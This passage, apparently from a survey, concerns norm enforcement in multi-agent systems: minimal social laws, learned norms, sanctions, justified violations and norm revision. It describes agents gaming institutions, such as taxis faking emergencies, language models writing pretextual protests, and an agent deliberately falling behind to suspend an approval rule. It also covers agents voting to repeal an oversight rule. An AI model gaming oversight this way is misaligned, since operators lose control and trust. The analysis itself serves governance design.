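Replacing a block with a fine also gives up the guarantee that the unwanted state cannot occur. A fine can only make that state less frequent, provided the agents respond to fines. *Deliberative Curation* argues that sanctions on AI agents cannot rely on deterrence alone and need technical enforcement as well, because the agents may keep no memory between sessions and lose little socially by misbehaving. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from Anchor's behaviour that an agent acts from its prompt and profile, so a sanction that changes neither may have no effect. Where sanctions fail, they write, technical controls on the agent's actions must take over.

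### Forbidding no more than necessary

Designers can also keep the block and make it as narrow as possible. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, gave this idea an exact form. They call a social law useful if it meets two conditions:

- However the agents behave within the law, the safety goals hold.
- For each of its own goals, every agent has a permitted strategy that achieves the goal whatever permitted strategies the others choose.

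A useful law is minimal if removing its bans on one or more strategies would always leave a law that is no longer useful.

Their main example is a ring of stations in a factory. At each time step a robot can move forward (clockwise), stay where it is or move back, and two robots at the same station have collided. Traffic Law 1 requires every robot to move forward at every step. All robots then rotate together and never collide. Traffic Law 2 prevents the same collisions with fewer bans:

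- A robot may not stay where it is if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may move back only if the two stations behind it are both free.

The table shows what each law permits in each situation a robot can find behind it.

| Next station back | Second station back | Law 1 permits | Law 2 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | forward | forward, stay, back |
| free | occupied | forward | forward, stay |
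| occupied | free | forward | forward |
| occupied | occupied | forward | forward |

Of the 12 combinations of four situations and three actions, Law 1 forbids 8 and Law 2 forbids 5. On a ring of 20 stations, a robot moving to the station just behind it needs 19 steps under Law 1, but only one under Law 2 if the two stations behind it are free.

Law 2 is safe because moving forward is always safe under it. If the next station has a robot in it, that robot must move on. If the next station is free but the one beyond it is occupied, the robot there may not move back. The designer cannot lift any of the five bans. For example, if a robot could stay put with another directly behind it, the one behind might move forward and hit it. The law would then need a new ban on moving forward, so it would no longer be a looser version of Law 2.

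Law 2 restricts the robots less than Law 1, but a robot has to observe two stations behind it to follow Law 2, whereas it can follow Law 1 without any sensors. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore set a second standard, simplicity, which favours laws that require an agent to tell fewer situations apart. Law 1 is simpler because it treats every situation alike, while Law 2 distinguishes three. They compare this with the rule that drivers on a country road may overtake when nothing is coming the other way. For a driver at night with unreliable headlamps, a complete ban would be better. An operator who does not know which sensors a black-box agent uses faces the same choice, and may have to accept the more restrictive law.

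An external guard could do the observing for the robots, but on this ring it could not enforce either law just by blocking moves. A robot whose move the guard blocks stays where it is, which Law 2 forbids when another robot is close behind. The guard could instead hold back the robot behind. That would prevent the collision, but a single robot that refused to move could then stop the whole ring.

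Counting bans can also hide what other agents lose when a ban is lifted. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe two agents that each choose between strategies a and b. Every combination succeeds except when the first agent chooses b and the second chooses a. If the law forbids the first agent from using b, the second can rely on either strategy. Lifting the ban gives the first agent another option but leaves the second able to rely only on b. For designers who want to avoid this, they define a stricter notion under which loosening a law must not make any agent's reliable strategy unreliable.

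Finding a minimal law is hard in general. Even deciding whether one particular ban can be removed is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give a fast algorithm for two agents that each have a fixed plan. It forbids an action only if the action could disrupt the other agent's plan, and allows all other actions in case an agent's goals change. This version has no safety goals, so the resulting law protects an agent that follows its plan but does not prevent collisions if both agents abandon their plans.

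### Learning which norms are redundant

When nobody can list all the unwanted states in advance, an institution can try to learn from experience which norms it needs. Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems*, do this for simulated cars at a junction. Their program, LION, monitors the traffic, proposes a norm after each new kind of collision and then looks for norms it can remove.

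Suppose two cars meet at a right angle, so that car A sees B on its left and B sees A on its right. "Give way to the left" stops A and "give way to the right" stops B, so either norm alone prevents the collision. Morales and colleagues call two such norms substitutable and treat adding the second as an unnecessary restriction. If a collision happens whenever either car breaks its norm, the two norms are complementary and LION keeps both.

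An earlier method, SIMON, could not recognise these relations. In 179 of 200 simulations, it settled on the same five general norms, which stood for 18 specific prohibitions and included giving way to both sides. In 96% of LION's own 200 simulations, its norms forbade only part of what SIMON's usual set forbade, and nothing else. On average, LION's sets contained 21% fewer specific prohibitions and prevented collisions slightly better. LION took 28% longer to settle, and its norms had more conditions for the cars to check.

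A redundant norm can still be useful when agents disobey. The simulated cars broke applicable norms 30% of the time. If both norms are in force and the cars decide independently, A and B collide only when both disobey, which happens in 9% of such meetings. If the institution drops one norm and the free car always drives on, they collide whenever the other car disobeys, which is 30% of the time. But under both norms, two obedient cars each wait for the other. The most liberal set of norms therefore suits a population that mostly complies, while an operator who expects violations may want to keep the redundant norm.

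LION also needs at least 20 observations of what happens when one car obeys a norm and the other does not before it can tell whether the norm is redundant. An institution that blocks every violation never gets this evidence, so to learn which norms are necessary it has to allow violations and accept the resulting collisions. This is harmless in a simulator, but no operator should let agents leak a confidential file to find out which leaks do damage.

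Learning norms also does not remove the central authority. *Online Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems* (2015) aims to coordinate agents without overregulation, but it relies on a central authority that monitors the system for undesired states. Reducing the number of restrictions this way requires more central observation.

### Trading safety against liveness

Once a law is minimal, loosening it further reduces safety. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) offers a way to compare sets of norms on safety and liveness. It weakens the usual definitions of both, because autonomous agents can always break norms. Safety then means that nothing bad happens without somebody being held to account, and liveness means that something good eventually happens or somebody is held to account. A hospital can therefore leak a patient's record and still meet the definition of safety, as long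 as someone is held to account for the leak.

One prohibition is stronger than another if it applies at least as often and forbids at least as much. For example, a ban on showing patient data to anyone, including colleagues, is stronger than a ban on showing it to outsiders. One set of norms is at least as safe as another if it contains every relevant prohibition that the other has in force. It is at least as live if the same holds for relevant commitments to do something useful.

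KONT makes this comparison separately for each mode of operation, a list of what agents can do at the time. A norm that is reasonable in one mode can block an action completely in another. For example, a norm that lets doctors operate with the patient's consent is useful on an ordinary day but allows no operations when the patients are unconscious.

Kafalı and colleagues tested two sets of norms on a simulated hospital with 48 possible surgical procedures. The strict set never lets outside doctors operate, while the looser set lets them operate when normal practice breaks down. The researchers scored liveness as the share of the 48 procedures that the norms support, and safety as the share of supported procedures that the hospital's own doctors perform.

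| Situation | Strict: liveness | Strict: safety | Looser: liveness | Looser: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

These figures quantify the complaint that rules exclude good solutions. In the emergency, doctors can perform 5 procedures under the strict norms and 35 under the looser ones. The safety score of 0.14 means that outside doctors, whom the hospital has not authenticated, perform 30 of the 35. The hospital's own doctors perform 5 under either set. KONT lets the designer see this tradeoff, but the designer still has to decide whether the 30 extra procedures are worth the use of unauthenticated doctors.

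The safety score can be misleading. During the server failure, the strict norms support no procedures, so the formula divides zero by zero, and Kafalı and colleagues report the highest possible score, 1.00, for a hospital that treats nobody. The score also counts every operation by an outside doctor as unsafe, even if nothing goes wrong.

Whether loosening norms trades safety for liveness can depend on the measure used. In their general discussion, Kafalı and colleagues say that moving from the strict norms to the looser ones raises liveness without reducing safety, because the new norm still requires doctors to be experts. In the emergency test, however, the same kind of move lowers the safety score from 1.00 to 0.14. A designer who wants to show that a set of norms is no stricter than necessary must first specify which harms count.

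### Moving enforcement into the agents

Yan and colleagues prefer to have agents supervise and sanction one another instead. They extended a language for writing norms so that sanctions have their own rules, and they illustrate the extension with an example of two agents.

| Time | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | a recorded value reaches 20, above the limit of 5 | Alice must achieve a set goal within 3 seconds |
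| 3 seconds | Alice has missed the deadline and is not in an emergency | Alice is due a fine of 20 |
| 3 seconds | a multiplier of 10 is also on record | Bob must fine Alice 200 within 2 seconds |
| 5 seconds, if Bob has acted | Alice has paid for the delay | nothing more |
| 5 seconds, if Bob has not acted | Bob has broken his own norm | Bob is due for removal from the system |

The language only determines which sanctions are due, and something else has to carry them out. Bob carries out Alice's fine, and Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can remove Bob. A third agent could have the duty to remove Bob, but then somebody would have to respond if that agent failed. The chain of agents that watch one another therefore ends in an external mechanism. In this example, the mechanism expels an agent, which restricts the agent more than blocking a single action would.

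Yan and colleagues also programmed the agents of myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. A plant agent assigns orders to unit agents, each of which runs a filling station. A valve agent at each station estimates how fast the liquid flows, which depends on the type of liquid and on how clogged the valve is. Under the norm, each bottle must contain the right amount of the right liquid, within a tolerance.

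Each unit agent keeps a running assessment of its valve agent. If a badly filled bottle pushes this assessment below a threshold, the unit agent tells the valve agent to correct its estimate, and after three failures in a row it orders the valve to clean itself. The plant agent assesses the unit agents in the same way. After a unit fails five times in a row, the plant agent stops sending orders to that unit and requests a repair of the station.

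Most of these sanctions, such as cleaning a clogged valve, correct faults that the threat of a sanction could not have prevented. They are a good example of correcting an unwanted state, but weaker evidence that agents with opposing interests can govern themselves. Yan and colleagues left trials in the physical plant to future work, and they assume that agents will carry out the sanctions required of them. That assumption is reasonable for a factory owner who programs every agent, but not for the operator of Alpha and Beta's platform.

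### What agent-side enforcement asks of an agent

This remedy restricts the agents' architecture. An external institution only needs to receive an agent's actions and be able to refuse or punish them. An agent in Yan and colleagues' design has to hold the norms in a form it can reason with, notice which of its actions they affect and decide whether to comply. To enforce norms on others, it must also recognise violations, choose a suitable sanction and apply it. The design is modular, so a valve agent can carry out sanctions without judging anyone, but every agent that judges needs the norms, a record of past sanctions and the program that interprets them. Alpha's vendor would have to build all of this into an agent whose workings the operator is not supposed to know.

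Earlier norm-aware designs show that moving norms inside an agent does not necessarily leave it freer. The designs below are all variants or close relatives of the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and the actions it has decided to take.

| Design | How norms enter the agent's decisions | Whether the agent can choose to violate |
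|---|---|---|
| BOID | obligations compete with desires and intentions under a fixed order of priority | only if the designer ranked desires above obligations |
| NoA | the agent discards actions that violate norms it has adopted | no |
| NoA, later version | the agent labels such actions and then deliberates | yes |
| Nu-BDI | the agent attaches the norms' conditions to its plans and subtracts penalties | yes |

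A BOID agent that always puts obligations first has no more choice about complying than one facing a guard. Meneguzzi and colleagues complain that earlier designs interfere with an agent's reasoning, for example by switching off parts of its plan library, and so limit autonomy more than the norms require. They add that NoA cannot accommodate agents built in other ways, and that BOID lacks a robust implementation and makes it hard for designers to foresee how large sets of rules interact.

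Internal enforcement can replace an agent's action with a different one, whereas a guard refuses the action and leaves the agent to think of another. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, study agents that meet new norms while running and have decided to follow them. They argue that adding the norms to an agent's goals or beliefs is not enough, so they add a mechanism that controls which action the agent takes next. The mechanism picks from the actions the agent would have chosen that comply with the norms. If there are none, the agent may take any other possible action that complies, even one it would never have chosen.

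The mechanism still cannot guarantee full compliance. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues show that some agents cannot comply with some sets of norms, most obviously when the norms contradict each other. To save computation, their mechanism also checks only the current state, so an agent can comply at every step until it reaches a state where no compliant action exists. The robot that entered the corridor with too little charge also failed to look ahead, and moving the norm from a guard into the robot would not have helped.

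Language-model agents can read norms without a special architecture, but they still have to enforce them. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, agents reported few crimes even when proof was certain. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) also found that reports by other agents were voluntary and sparse, so many violations could go unreported. It suggests requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds as a condition of staying on the platform, giving small rewards for reports that prove accurate, and considering whether a report concerns a direct rival. Somebody other than the agents would have to state, check and enforce each of these rules.

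Leaving enforcement entirely to the agents could also restrict them more. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that informal norms without explicit oversight can become entrenched and exclude agents that do not conform. Other agents might then refuse to deal with a newcomer that works in an unusual but harmless way. On a platform with published norms, the newcomer's owner could at least look up which rule it had broken and ask the operator to change the rule.

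## Justified violations and the revision of norms

A newcomer whose harmless method breaks a rule can ask the operator to change the rule, but sometimes there is no time to ask. Bench-Capon describes two trains that run in opposite directions and share a narrow tunnel. To prevent a crash, the eastbound train may enter only when the westbound train is well away from the tunnel. Now suppose the westbound train breaks down inside, and its passengers can get out only if the eastbound train violates this norm and goes in, slowly and carefully.

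Slavkovik and colleagues give two more examples. In the first, a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger with a medical emergency through a 50 km/h zone, and keeping to the limit delays treatment. In the second, a robot guide dog must obey its user, who tells it to cross because the light is green, but the robot detects a car running the red light. Both norms make sense in ordinary conditions, but someone could die if the machines obey them in these cases.

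A designer who foresees an emergency can write an exception. In the notation of the station program, the rule {over50, ¬emergency} ⇒ viol1 would fine only the taxis that have no emergency. Bench-Capon notes that laws often have exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. The train norm already has both, since trains must keep moving, but the eastbound train must wait at the tunnel unless the westbound train is away. Nobody foresaw a breakdown, however, so the norm has no exception for one. If the institution physically blocks the eastbound train, it can't enter the tunnel even with a good reason. If the institution only fines violations, the train can go in, and somebody can decide afterwards whether it deserves the fine. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore warn against replacing norms with blocks just because blocking is easy in a digital environment.

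### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues call an intentional violation disobedience and distinguish four types.

- **Direct violation.** The agent expects to escape the sanction or thinks the violation is worth it. A taxi speeds on an empty, dry road to arrive sooner.
- **Justified exception.** The agent has a reason that it expects the institution to accept. A taxi speeds because its passenger needs a doctor.
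- **Civil disobedience.** The agent breaks the norm openly to get it changed, and accepts the sanction. Activists post pictures of breasts on a social network that bans them, because the ban also catches videos about checking for cancer.
- **Trolling.** The agent breaks the norm for show and offers no reason. A car always exceeds the limit because its owner wants everyone to know that the rich can afford the fines.

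The institution opens a record for every event it observes. The record contains the action and its circumstances, the evidence, the agent's account of what happened and any argument the agent offers. The institution then takes four steps.

1. It works out which norms applied and which of them the agent broke. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to resolve this first.
2. It checks the agent's argument. If the agent offers a justification that holds up, and the enforcement policy allows a waiver for this violation, the case is an exception.
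3. It sorts the remaining cases. A valid excuse makes the violation unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public protest, a valid explanation and a willingness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public violation, no reason, and signs such as boasting that the agent wants the sanction. Everything else is a direct violation.
4. It responds according to the type.

| Case | What the record shows | Type | Response |
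|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on an empty road | no valid argument | direct violation | a fine, and a check on whether monitoring needs improving |
| Taxi with a patient | a justification that holds up | exception | no fine, but the violation stays on record |
| Activist's pictures | a public call for a new rule, and acceptance of the ban | civil disobedience | a ban, and a report to those who review the norms |
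| Boastful car | boasting and no reason | trolling | a fine, and no say in reform |

The waiver does not change the speed limit. The violation stays on record, so the institution can count how often emergencies occur and consider a written exception.

Slavkovik and colleagues also model how an activist decides whether to protest by adding up the weights of the reasons on each side. In their example, the reasons for posting openly have a weight of 8 in favour of posting and 5 against obeying. The reasons for obeying have a weight of 4 in favour of obeying and 3 against posting. Posting is acceptable because the 8 in its favour is at least the 3 against it, and the activist has to post because the 5 against obeying is more than the 4 in favour of it. Avoiding a ban accounts for 2 of that 4. If a harsher ban raised the 2 to 4, obeying would have 6 in its favour and 5 against it, and the activist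 could reasonably stay silent. An institution that punishes protest severely may therefore hear less about its bad norms.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that they would have learned no more about the weaknesses of their design from a toy system than they did from analysis. Working through harder cases by hand does reveal some weaknesses.

### Reasons that are false or missing

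Under the paper's minimum standard, the institution accepts an argument that is relevant, fits the agent's own account and does not conflict with highly reliable evidence, even if nothing confirms it. A taxi with a healthy passenger can therefore claim an emergency, and the institution will accept the claim if nobody can see into the cab.

A false claim also carries no extra penalty, because the institution treats a failed justification the same as offering none, as a direct violation. Suppose speeding gains a taxi 200, the fine is 1,000 and the institution detects half of all violations. The expected fine is 500, which is enough to deter speeding. But if false emergencies earn a waiver more than 60% of the time, the expected fine drops below 200 and speeding becomes profitable. The institution could fine false claims separately or require outside evidence, such as a signed statement from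 the hospital. A strict evidence requirement would, however, punish some taxis whose emergencies were real but left no record.

Trolls can also pass as civil disobedients, since an agent counts as a troll only if it gives no reason. The boastful owner could have the car publish a complaint that speed limits are too low and announce that it accepts the fine. If the explanation passes the check, the case is classed as civil disobedience and goes to the people who review the norms. A language model can write such a complaint for any violation. But a sincere activist who asks for a new rule and also asks not to be banned fails the test for civil disobedience, so the institution records a direct violation and the protest does not reach the reviewers. It would be safer to review each proposal on its merits, whatever the agent's motives.

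An agent that cannot explain why it broke a norm is the most likely to be punished for a justified violation. Slavkovik and colleagues assume no particular architecture, but they do assume that agents can give reasons. Suppose two taxis break the same norm while carrying equally ill passengers. The first reports the emergency and avoids a fine. The second runs a learned policy that outputs only steering and speed, so it cannot report the emergency. If the institution cannot establish a reason, it treats the case as a "direct violation" and fines the second taxi.

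This weakens the claim that an institution doesn't constrain the agent's design. The vendor may still build the driving system however it likes, but it has to add something that records and reports why the taxi was speeding. For exceptions, the institution can remove even that requirement, because a hospital can confirm that the passenger was ill without any help from the taxi. Civil disobedience and trolling are harder cases because they depend on what the agent wants, which the institution has to infer from the agent's statements and behaviour. An agent's stated reason may have little to do with what produced the action.

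The design also assumes that the institution never makes mistakes. Slavkovik and colleagues leave appeals to future work, although a taxi would need to appeal if the institution rejected a genuine emergency.

### Changing norms while the system runs

A waiver helps only one taxi, so if the same emergency keeps happening, the norm itself should change. *Programming Norm Change* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer, 2010) lets designers write rules for changing norms into the institution's program. Each rule states a condition, the norms to withdraw when it holds and the norms to put in their place. A city could use one rule to loosen its speed limit for taxis carrying patients whenever no ambulance is available, and another to lower the limit from 50 to 30 during school hours.

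Changing a general norm is different from changing the particular duties it has already created. Suppose Alpha and Beta's platform shortens the deadline for returning files from seven days to two. Beta's agent received a file yesterday, under the old deadline. The designer has to decide whether the agent has six days left to return it or one.

The designer of these rules decides in advance which changes are possible, so the rules do not help in a situation that nobody foresaw. They also let an agent trigger a change by bringing about the condition for it. If the platform suspended the approval rule whenever work fell behind schedule, Alpha's agent could fall behind on purpose.

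A system can also look for norms that need changing. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes a supervisor that monitors whether agents follow the norms and whether the system meets its objectives, and uses both to decide what to revise. Better enforcement will not help if the agents already obey and the system still misses its objectives, while a norm may be unnecessary if the system meets them even though agents violate it.

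### Learning a better norm from recorded journeys

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, automate the revision for agents they treat as black boxes. Their program takes the current norm and a set of recorded highway journeys, each labelled good or bad for the system's objectives. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) describes the ideal as a norm that every good run obeys and every bad run violates. Deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, so the program approximates one by generating many variants of the current norm and keeping the one that most accurately separates the good journeys from the bad.

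One norm, for example, prohibits cars that enter the second kilometre from exceeding 70 km/h until they reach the seventh. The program can change any of the norm's three parts.

| Part of the norm | Original | A weaker version | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | cars, from km 2 | cars, from km 4 | all vehicles, from km 2 |
| What it forbids | over 70 km/h | over 90 km/h | over 50 km/h |
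| When it ends | km 7 | km 5 | km 9 |

An alteration may mix the two, for example by lowering the limit but ending it sooner.

Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 traffic simulations, each with a randomly chosen speed norm and 1,500 vehicles. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norms. A ten-kilometre journey was labelled good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. The program received the labels but not these criteria. The table gives averages, with both kinds of error as a share of all journeys.

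| Norm | Journeys sorted correctly | Good but forbidden | Bad but allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 3% | 44% |
| Weakened | 56% | under 1% | 44% |
| Strengthened | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| Altered | 78% | 4% | 18% |

Most of the original norms were too loose, so nearly all the improvement came from tightening them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would loosen a norm that blocks good outcomes. Loosening removed most of the wrongly forbidden journeys, but there were few to begin with.

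The gains were much smaller on new data. On journeys recorded with no norm in force, the altered norms classified 59% correctly, compared with 50% for the originals. The median rose only from 61% to 62%.

These figures also measure only how well a norm sorts journeys that have already happened, and a norm can score well by forbidding almost everything. In one simulation, where accuracy rose by 88 percentage points, the error rates imply that at least 70% of journeys were bad ones that the new norm forbade. Dell'Anna and colleagues did not put the revised norms into force and measure the traffic again, so it is unknown whether drivers who obeyed that norm would have had better journeys.

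The method can even revise a norm in the wrong direction. If a speed limit is so low that it causes a traffic jam, every journey is slow and therefore bad, and nobody breaks the limit. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that the program can then produce only stricter norms, although the road needs a looser one. A stricter norm would score better on the recorded data because it would forbid more of the bad journeys. The researchers suggest collecting data under different norms, or under none. As with LION, the operator would have to accept some harm to get this evidence.

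The program could not write an exception for the taxi with a patient either, because its norms can refer to positions, speeds, distances and whether the vehicle is a car or a truck, but not to emergencies. At best, it could set a higher limit for all cars. It also treats the labels as correct, so whoever assigns them largely determines the norm. If the evaluator counts only emissions and travel time, a fast drive that saved a patient may be labelled a bad journey.

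### Rules for the rule-makers

An institution that can change its norms needs norms about changing them. Thomas King's thesis, *Governing Governance*, sets out a formal framework with two kinds of constraint on rule-makers, one on what their rules should be and the other on how they can change them.

Higher-level rules set requirements for lower-level rules. In the European Union, for example, national laws must comply with EU directives, and both must comply with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled a directive requiring the storage of communications data, because it violated the Charter. A computer cannot compare such texts directly, since one is about stored data and the other about private life. King connects them with counts-as rules, which here apply to norms as well as to facts. For instance, a duty to store everyone's call records might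 count as an interference with private life.

When a set of rules fails the check, the framework searches for the smallest additions, deletions and modifications that would make it compliant, to stay close to what its designer intended. Suppose a city adopts the higher rule that no traffic norm may penalise getting a patient to hospital. The 50 km/h limit fails, and a small repair is to add an exception for emergencies. If a higher rule instead capped speeds near schools below 50 km/h, the city would have to lower the limit there. The check finds only faults that someone has written a higher rule about.

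Secondary rules determine whether a change to a norm takes effect. If a majority vote of the council counts as changing the speed limit, and an official rewrites the limit without a vote, the old limit still applies. The institution can refuse to recognise the unauthorised change, much as AMELI rejects an invalid message, so the procedure for changing norms is enforced by something like regimentation. The content of norms is controlled by something more like sanctioning, because a bad norm that passes a proper vote is in force until a higher authority strikes it down.

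If a software guard reads its norms from a file, anyone who can edit the file can change what the guard blocks, whether or not the change is valid. The program that loads the norms therefore has to accept only changes that have passed the validity check.

King, Dignum and Jonker, in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, explain that that check is difficult because a rule change both depends on the current institutional facts and alters them. Suppose that on Monday the council votes to require a two-thirds majority for all later changes. On Tuesday, 60% of members vote to raise a speed limit. The limit stays the same if Monday's vote was valid, but goes up if that vote broke some other procedural rule. A change can also be retroactive. If the council lowers the limit from 50 to 30 and backdates the change by a month, taxis that obeyed the old limit can become offenders. The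 United States Constitution forbids laws of this kind. To apply such a ban, an institution has to work out what a proposed change would do before it can tell whether the change is valid.

An operator also uses secondary rules to decide who may revise the norms. If agents could change the norms on their platform by vote, Alpha and Beta could repeal the approval rule and share the file legally, even if its owner objected. The operator could instead accept proposals from protests and data-driven programs, but require people to decide whether to enact them. That is sensible for the approval rule, because a leak caused by a mistaken change could not be undone. Waiting for people to decide would be too slow for a taxi with a patient on board, so the norm must already include an emergency exception, or the taxi must be able to break the norm and explain why later.
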